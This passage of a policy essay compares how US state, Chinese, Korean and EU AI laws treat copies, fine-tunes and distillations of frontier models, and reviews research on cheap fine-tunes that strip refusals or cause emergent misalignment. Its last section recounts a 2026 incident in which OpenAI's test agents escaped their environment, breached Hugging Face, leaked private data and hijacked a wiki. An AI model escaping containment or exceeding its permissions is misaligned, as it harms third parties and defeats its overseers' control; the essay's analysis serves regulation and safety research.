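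As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers a model, distilled or not, only if it passes 10^26 operations. The amendments removed the distillation rule and both dollar thresholds for compute, and adopted California's test of $500 million in revenue for a large frontier developer. The definition includes training applied to "a preceding foundation model", but that phrase does not easily describe a teacher model, since the student's developer trains a separate set of weights. The teacher's compute therefore seems not to count, although the Act no longer mentions distillation.

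According to Cooley, the amendments also removed the yearly independent audit and the ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law now mostly requires developers to publish and report information, with shorter deadlines than California's for reporting safety incidents. Cooley advises firms that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them. This advice is sensible because New York copied California's ambiguous definition of a frontier developer. New York's financial regulator, which will supervise the law, has broad power to make rules, so it may be able to resolve the ambiguity sooner than California can.

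New York also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If the three modifiers in the earlier chain planned their work together, New York could therefore treat them as a single frontier developer. Their combined 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold, although no single firm's share does. The same argument would be harder to make in California because SB 53's own list of definitions does not include "person".

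### Illinois and the sale of a model

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that it goes beyond the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, a requirement New York had just dropped. The audits start in 2028 and cover large frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's definition of a frontier model, including the passage on later fine-tuning. Its definition of a frontier developer is shorter, covering a person who trains a frontier model, or starts to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. This still seems to require that the person's own training be large enough, but it doesn't expressly say, as California's definition does, that the person must have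 used the computing power. A fine-tuner would therefore have slightly less text to rely on in Illinois than in California or New York.

Illinois and New York also have a rule that applies when a model changes owners. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. The statement must identify the company, its main owners (for a private company, those with at least 5%) and its contacts. The developer must renew it every year in Illinois, every two years in New York, and in both states "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

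A regulator would learn from the filing that a model had been sold, but the other duties do not clearly pass to the buyer. Suppose the Californian developer sold its model outright to an investment company that has never trained one. The seller has trained a model, so it remains a frontier developer in New York. The buyer has the weights and controls who may use them, but it has trained nothing, so it doesn't fit the definition. If it resold access to the model, neither state's transparency rules would clearly apply to it.

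New York's law lets the regulator act against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without the required filing, but it never defines a large frontier model. Read alone, this provision could cover the buyer, or even the bank in case 2, which operates a copy. But it refers to a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers, so the provision probably covers only them. A buyer would still be wise to ask the regulator.

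### California's earlier rule for copies and derivatives

California's lawmakers took a quite different approach in 2024, when they passed SB 1047. The bill named a model's copies and altered versions and assigned responsibility for them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September that year, but it remains the most explicit American attempt to do this.

Under the bill, a "covered model" was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the term also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations than that, a copy changed after training in some other way, and a copy combined with other software. An agent built on a licensed copy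 would have been a derivative because it combined the copy with other software, even if its builder had not changed the weights.

The final version of SB 1047 added a cost limit for fine-tuning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the fine-tuner was responsible for a fine-tune that cost $10 million or more, and the original developer remained responsible for a cheaper one. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tune in case 3 would cost about $8,000, so the original developer would have had to take reasonable care over what versions like it might do.

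This would have closed the gap that SB 53 leaves. A company would have been responsible for every copy and every light fine-tune, and it would have had the money and knowledge to test for dangerous changes before releasing the weights. If $8,000 of training could remove a model's refusals, the developer would have had to consider that before releasing it. The bill also required the developer to be able to shut down the model and any derivatives still under its control. The bank's copy would have been a derivative too, but the developer would not have had to shut it down, because it was on the bank's servers and outside the developer's control.

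The objection is that the original developer would be responsible for changes made by strangers. A company that published its weights could not know who would fine-tune them, on what data or for what purpose, and critics feared that many companies would choose not to publish. This objection is reasonable, but it is weaker for changes that a developer can easily predict and reproduce in its own laboratory, such as removing refusals, than for changes it can't, such as teaching a model a rare and dangerous skill from a private dataset.

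SB 1047's fine-tuning limit was also a fixed quantity, 3 × 10^25 operations, whereas the EU's is one-third of the original model's training compute. The SB 1047 limit is a quarter of the training compute for the model in the six cases, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations. As models grew, fine-tuners would have become responsible after proportionally smaller changes. The bill did allow for its numbers to be revised. Its text on LegiPlex, a legislative database, would have created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year.

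Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped derivatives. The activities that made a derivative under SB 1047 now appear in SB 53's definition of "deploy", which means to make a frontier model available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A large developer therefore has to assess at release what others might do with its model. That includes some of what they might build on it, because SB 53 excludes harm from a combination with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. After release, however, the developer has no express duty to track each modified copy.

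### Federal rules

The federal government briefly regulated model weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that mainly concerned advanced chips. It also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download.

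Export law works well for copies because the control applies to the file and to anyone who wants to export it, whether they trained the model, licensed it or bought it. A bank that wanted to move its unmodified copy to a data centre abroad would have had to check whether it needed a licence, although it is not a developer in any of the three states. But an export rule does not set what the holder must test or report at home. The department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

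Later federal proposals again focus on developers. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 that would give larger developers more duties. Crowell & Moring mention a federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much compute makes a model "frontier". The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so, a federal definition could replace all three state definitions.

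### China's filings for services

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public there. The measures set no compute threshold, and a company that offers its service through an API can count as a provider.

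In China, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. A company that offers its own model must file with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, through its provincial office. A company whose application directly calls an already filed model, through an API or otherwise, only has to register with the local office. At the end of 2024 the regulator counted 302 filed services, and local offices had registered 105 applications during that year.

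A single model can therefore have one filing and dozens of registrations, and the authorities know each company that faces the public. This approach suits case 1 and ordinary applications built on an API very well. The regulator doesn't need to decide whether two products contain "the same" model, because each product has a company that is responsible for what it shows the public.

The distinction is harder to draw when a company runs its own copy of the weights. A bank that uses its copy only for internal work falls outside the Measures. If it offers the public a chatbot, registration might be enough for an unmodified copy of a filed model, since the rule isn't limited to APIs. But a fine-tuned copy no longer simply calls the filed model, so a full filing is the safer assumption. China has not published a percentage of compute, like the EU's third, at which the procedure changes. The Californian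 model faces a further obstacle, because under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, providers that build on someone else's foundation model are to use one that has been filed.

Distillation does not change the filing requirement. The competitor in case 4 would have to file for its public chatbot however it trained the small model and however little compute it used. The Measures require training data and foundation models to come from lawful sources, so a firm that collected a rival's answers in breach of the rival's terms might not comply. But they have no rule that passes a duty from the teacher model to the student.

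### South Korea's developers and users

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts duties on AI businesses that develop AI and provide it to others, and on those that use AI from such developers to offer their own products or services. In the Act, "user" means someone who receives the finished product or service, not a business in the second group.

The Act's safety duties apply to AI systems above a certain amount of cumulative training compute. For these systems, businesses must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way of managing safety incidents. The decree that implements the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Unlike in the American states, a system must also meet conditions about how advanced its technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights.

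The wording also differs from theirs in who might owe the duties, because the safety article addresses AI businesses in general, not only the one that did the training. A bank that put its unmodified copy into a product for customers would be a business of the second kind, and might share the safety duties with the Californian developer. If it used the copy only for its own staff, it would look more like a user. For a fine-tune, "cumulative" compute most naturally includes the original training, so a small change would not take the model below the threshold. The Act does not specify how two firms should divide the work, and a firm that has added 6 × 10^21 operations may not have the information to assess the rest.

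### Cases 2, 3 and 4 compared

The table assumes that the companies do business where each law applies. "Silent" means that the text has no rule on the point, even if its general definitions lead to an answer.

| Law | Case 2: bank runs an unmodified copy | Case 3: another firm fine-tunes lightly | Case 4: competitor distils a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developer keeps its duties; bank has none | Silent on inherited compute; probably no duties for the fine-tuner | Silent on distillation; no duties below 10^26 operations |
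| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A derivative; original developer responsible | A derivative; original developer responsible below the limit | Silent; the student is not a copy |
| China's Interim Measures | Bank covered only if it serves the public | Fine-tuner covered if it serves the public; silent on how much change requires a full filing | Competitor covered if it serves the public; silent on duties inherited from the teacher |
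| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Bank may share duties if it offers a product to customers | Probably still above the compute threshold; silent on how the firms divide the duties | Silent on distillation; student far below the compute threshold |

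## Can a small fine-tune change a model's risk more than compute rules assume?

The EU's one-third rule and the American training thresholds leave nearly all fine-tuners without safety duties of their own. That is reasonable if a little extra training can change a model's risk only a little. Experiments give good reason to doubt this, though the evidence is stronger for some kinds of change than for others. A fine-tune can remove safeguards, so the model answers dangerous requests it used to refuse. It can alter the model's disposition, meaning how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. It can also add capability, so the model succeeds at tasks it used to fail.

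### The size of a small fine-tune

Take a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Another firm now fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

The one-third threshold for this model is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 500,000 times the compute used in the fine-tune. The fine-tune takes 20 minutes and costs less than a dollar on one of the chips from the first section, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take about 167,000 chip-hours and cost about $330,000. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 200 million times the size of the fine-tune, if only the firm's own training counts.

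### Lost safeguards

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI had its researchers act as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of more than a million dollars to estimate the worst-case risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of their fine-tunes cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks.

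Much less training can be enough to undo a model's safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards resist tampering and found that researchers could consistently undo the safeguards within several hundred training steps or fewer. In each step, the training algorithm processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. At the batch size in the paper's own experiments, 300 steps come to about 10 million tokens, the same as the small fine-tune above.

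Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, one of the strongest existing safeguards quickly stopped working. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites another experiment in which harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models. The firm in case 3 could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident and never notice if it tested only its own task. It uses a billion tokens, a hundred times as many as the small fine-tune, but is still far below the EU threshold.

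### Altered disposition

A model that has lost its refusals does what a malicious user asks, but fine-tuning can also change a model's disposition so that it responds harmfully to harmless questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on about 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security holes. The requests did not ask for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the holes. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed a wish to harm or control humans.

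The content of the data caused this. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in comparison models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. Training on secure code takes about as much compute as training on the same amount of insecure code, so a compute threshold low enough to catch the harmful run would also catch the harmless one. If an example averages 500 tokens, the dataset is 3 million tokens. Training the Californian developer's model on it would take about one two-millionth of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold.

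How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Betley's team found a rate of 20% on eight questions it picked after seeing that the answers were interesting. They report a rate of 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, which is the fairer figure.

Researchers at OpenAI then showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety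 training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the misalignment is not just a side effect of lost refusals.

Later replications make the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of either insecure or secure code and compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. But training on insecure code made only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B significantly more misaligned in both of two training runs, and three other models in one of the two.

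Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models. This is partly unsurprising, because many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which is close to what the models were trained on. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found misalignment in all four of its models after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. One of the four had been pretrained on data chosen to make it better behaved, but this gave it no meaningful protection.

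In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, larger models tended to shift more (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models). This was mostly because of the models with more than about 200 billion parameters, which were too few to establish a firm trend. If the trend holds, the models in the strictest legal class are also the easiest to shift, yet the one-third rule gives their modifiers the largest compute allowance. All these experiments used open-weight models or GPT-4o, so it is unclear how easily the most capable closed models of 2026 would shift.

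How a firm fine-tunes a model also affects the risk. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after 8 of the 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But changing the learning rate doesn't change the compute, so a regulator who knows only the compute can't tell whether a firm took this precaution.

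It is also uncertain how often ordinary business data would alter a model's disposition. Most of the harmful training data in these experiments was written by AI models and was uniformly bad by design. When Wang and colleagues used natural human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on web documents about villains and domination. The documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

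Fine-tuning data can change a model's disposition even when it looks harmless. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird classifications shifted a model's apparent identity. Small fine-tunes can therefore have this effect, but nobody has shown that they commonly do in ordinary commercial use.

### Added capability

There is less evidence that a small fine-tune can make a model much better at something dangerous. In its worst-case study, OpenAI trained the biology version of gpt-oss to use a web browser and fine-tuned it on expert data. On one test of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Much of the increase came from removing refusals, which exposed knowledge the model already had. On a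 test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals were not a problem, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts, despite training aimed at that skill.

Fine-tuning improved the model's cybersecurity ability very little. The original model never refused the test problems, so there were no refusals to remove. After fine-tuning on 264 hacking-contest challenges, its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. No version could complete any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints.

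Wallace and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned models remained less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers agreed that fine-tuning had not taken gpt-oss to that level. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, so outside results deserve extra weight. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, and this result is less reassuring than OpenAI's own biology results. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might get further.

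Even an attacker spending $1 million to $10 million might not meet the EU criterion. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys roughly 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2% to 18% of the one-third threshold for the Californian developer's model.

A developer can make dangerous knowledge harder to restore by leaving it out of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents without harming the models' general abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text related to such threats, which took 17 hours on two chips.

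The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training. The fine-tune was only about 0.06% of the original training, or about 1/600 of the one-third threshold, though it was some 30 times as large as the small fine-tune above. Fine-tuning can remove refusals within a few hundred steps, but it had not fully restored the missing knowledge after 10,000. However, the models were small, and the tests mostly used multiple-choice questions about background facts, which do not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

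A lenient rule for small fine-tunes is therefore safer when the original developer has filtered its training data well than when the model already has dangerous capabilities and only its refusals prevent people from using them.

### Capability without any training

Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information about biological threats when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about these threats, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Someone could supply the missing knowledge in much the same way by connecting such a model to a search engine, without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also find easily searchable information without the model, which limits the added danger.

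Tools and prompts can also raise ordinary performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as giving a model tools, writing better prompts, or generating several answers and selecting the best. It compared them by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. For most of the techniques, the answer was more than five times as much, and for some, more than twenty times.

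A modifier who just reaches the EU's one-third threshold increases the model's total training compute by a factor of only 1.33. A technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute can therefore improve performance by more than the training that makes a firm a new provider. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a 20-fold gain would be equivalent to training with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The comparison is rough because each gain applies only to particular tasks.

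These estimates date from 2023 and may be too high for newer models whose developers have already trained them to reason and use tools. Wallace and colleagues tried several extra techniques on gpt-oss, including having the model generate several possible next steps and choose between them, but none improved its cybersecurity results by more than four percentage points. In biology, having several copies vote on questions did not help, but web browsing did, so the gain seems to depend on whether the technique supplies something the model lacks.

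None of these techniques makes a firm the provider of a new model, because the weights stay the same. Any duty would have to apply to the system the firm builds around the model.

### The case for compute rules

Defenders of compute rules can accept most of this evidence and still cite the Commission's reasons for its rule, that compute is easy to estimate and that most fine-tuning should stay free of provider duties. Regulators can also apply a compute rule without agreeing on what a dangerous disposition is. Lowering the threshold would cover thousands of firms that fine-tune a model to translate documents or answer customers' questions, without separating risky fine-tunes from safe ones.

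They can also argue that the original provider should deal with ordinary modifications, as SB 1047 would have required, because one round of testing before release can cover changes that thousands of customers might make. Davidson and colleagues note that a wide range of people could enhance a leading model, which makes it hard to supervise each of them. OpenAI showed with its study of gpt-oss that a provider can run such tests, and it wrote in the model card that the assessment of an open-weight release should include reasonable ways a malicious party could modify the model.

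This works for lost refusals, which a provider can easily reproduce, but less well for changes in disposition, which depend on data the provider has never seen. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that would let a provider predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

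The argument also depends on the law making the original provider responsible for small fine-tunes by unrelated firms, which is unclear in the EU and doubtful in the American states. If nobody has to deal with a foreseeable modification, it helps little that compute is easy to check.

### Triggers based on behaviour

A law could instead apply based on whether the altered model behaves differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out how to measure this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission says the series of studies that includes this one informed the guidelines, although the guidelines use compute as their criterion.

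Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare the two models' capability profiles. An evaluator scores each model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

d = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

If the original model scores 3, 4, 2 and 3 and the fine-tune scores 3, 4, 4 and 2, the distance between them is 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The fine-tune would count as a new model if this distance exceeded some limit. This measure would handle successive changes by different firms better than the one-third rule does, because the distances add up when the changes go in the same direction. If three firms each improved the same skill by one point, the last model would be three points from the original, however little compute each firm had used.

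Another method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models are right 70% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 1 means the models always choose the same answers with certainty, and a low value suggests that fine-tuning changed the model a great deal. An evaluator can use this method to focus on a sensitive subject, but the result depends heavily on which questions they choose.

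The preferred method has a serious gap because it measures only the distance between models' capability profiles. A model can lose its refusals and keep exactly the same abilities, and the distance would be zero. The same is true of a model that has become deceptive without becoming more skilled. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies affect its risk, but they leave measuring them to future work. Their method would therefore be a poor test for these two changes, which are the ones small fine-tunes most clearly cause.

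Researchers have started to build tests for those tendencies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,202 test items for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous activities. The benchmark compares each model before and after fine-tuning, leaves out questions too close to the training data, and checks separately whether the model has simply become less competent. The researchers applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. Some models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours had changed, so a legal test based on a single score could treat different risks as equal.

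Such a test would not cost much compared with the fine-tune in case 3, which cost about $8,000. If the firm collected ten answers to each of the 3,202 items from both the original model and its fine-tune, it would have about 64,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and two operations per parameter for each token, a trillion-parameter model would need about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 44 chip-hours, to generate them. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to about $90. The real bill might be several times higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models and other models have to grade the answers.

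Testing for dangerous capabilities costs far more, because it requires experts. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out more than 100 laboratory protocols from their own work, kept the best 52, and asked 12 experts to answer the test questions as a human baseline. It then had to fine-tune the model further to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. A small firm could not repeat this for every new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues call measuring behavioural change "moderately burdensome" and suggest cheaper substitutes, such as the amount and variety of training data or the size of the change to the weights. Before relying on a substitute, a regulator would have to show by experiment that it predicts behaviour. The comparison between secure and insecure code suggests that the amount of data, at least, will not predict it well.

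Inspecting the model's internals might be cheaper. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern that was active in all the misaligned models they examined and helped distinguish them from the others. They associate this pattern with a "toxic persona". Schreiber and Goldstein mention a method that looks for misalignment in the direction fine-tuning moved the weights, but researchers have so far tested it only on models with about 7 billion parameters.

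A rule triggered by changes in a model's behaviour would also need to specify when to test. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model further on about 200 harmless examples. A firm's model could therefore count as new in law and lose that status within a day. Test results also vary with the questions, the model that grades the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. A regulator would have to fix all of these in advance, or a firm could choose the combination that gave the result it wanted. But a fixed, public test is easier to train for, and Domingues and colleagues point to fine-tunes that pass standard tests and misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues.

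A short standard test would work best for a firm that may have changed its model's risk by accident and wants to find out. It would work less well for someone who removes refusals on purpose, because they already know the result and are unlikely to report it. The test could be a condition for releasing a fine-tune of any model with systemic risk, while the amount of compute used would still determine who must write the documentation.

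## Do obligations reach copies that are internal, openly released or stolen?

Most of the duties described so far begin when a developer offers a model to someone else. But a developer can also keep a model for its own staff, publish the weights for anyone to copy, or lose a copy to theft. California's law expressly covers internal use, while EU law covers it only under conditions that companies can dispute. Publishing the weights reduces a provider's EU duties for ordinary models but not for the most powerful ones. For stolen copies, both laws regulate how the developer protects the weights and what it reports, but put almost no duties on whoever holds the copy afterwards.

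### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. Under paragraph 53 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model that only its developer's staff use can still count as placed on the market. It does if its work is essential to something the developer offers outsiders, or if its work affects people's rights in the Union. Both conditions come from recital 97 of the Act, which excludes a company's own model only if its use is purely internal and meets neither condition.

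Suppose the Californian developer has a second model that it hasn't released. If staff use it only to summarise meetings, the Act's model duties don't apply. If the company uses it to screen applicants for jobs in Dublin, the company has a provider's duties because the model affects people's rights. If the model filters dangerous requests to the company's public chatbot, it is arguably essential to a service. A model that writes code and designs experiments for the company's next model is harder to classify, because its work leads to a product but today's products would run without it. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment.

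The Act may cover internal models by another route. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which can include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this would cover much of the internal use that matters, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much. But a system that runs in California for staff in California is not obviously for use in the Union.

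The Act also has two exceptions for research. One covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exception would cover a model that a small team builds and studies in isolation, but not one that helps build the company's next product. AI has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, so the analogy helps only in clear cases. The word "solely" supports the narrow reading better, since a general-purpose model that also handles coding and personnel work has more than one purpose.

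The other exception covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A company that never releases a model could claim years later that it is still testing it. Pistillo argues that the exception ends once the company puts the model to work internally. That seems right, but he says the wider question of internal use is open, and the Act doesn't mention internal use as directly as California's law does.

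Whether obligations cover internal models matters because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If a company plans to release a model, the EU AI Act's risk duties already apply during development. The Commission expects the company to estimate the training compute before the main training run, so the company may have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training has finished. A company that plans never to release the model can argue that it doesn't have to do any of this.

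SB 53 avoids the problem because its duties depend on who trained the model. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review those risks before it uses a model extensively internally. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public learns less, because the developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so their main duty for a purely internal model is to report critical safety incidents.

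### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the model repository Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running the agents itself to measure their hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than on its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

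METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside account with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In his summary, Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate test environments. They were instances of at least two models, all run by one company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. So their report is better evidence about that week than about the preceding two months, when OpenAI's own timeline already shows agents communicating without permission.

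Any duties would have fallen on OpenAI, since no customer or downstream firm was involved, but the EU duties may not have begun. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties for models with systemic risk begin when a provider places the model on the market, and OpenAI never released the main model.

This became a practical problem when the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on the Euronews report, says experts doubt the AI Act applies, because it excludes testing before release. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and the escape affects the EU market.

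The official's position makes sense as policy but is hard to find in the text. OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need, so the tests are arguably essential to a service. But paragraph 53 is about using a model to carry out a process, and here the model was what OpenAI was testing. The condition about people's rights fits slightly better, since the agents obtained some private data, but it also seems to concern the developer's intended use. The Act does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it poorly describes a laboratory test that went wrong.

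The case that OpenAI's duties applied is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, those duties covered the model throughout its lifecycle, including further internal tests. They might have covered the research model too. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so OpenAI's duties for a released model also covered the research model if both came from the same run.

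Both arguments depend on circumstances that may be absent in a future incident. If a wholly new, unreleased model committed a breach, the AI Office could have only the official's broader theory to rely on. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, a company must report a cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. OpenAI identified its agents' link to the breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 25 July. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for a late report, because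 the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. According to The Next Web, the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people.

Two other incidents raised the question of how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, mostly messages to one another. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, but OpenAI filed an incident report. The other was an attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, which outside researchers linked to OpenAI's agents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the attack but had received no formal report, and that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. Outside researchers also discovered the wiki takeover, which suggests a weakness in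 a system that relies on providers to notice incidents first.

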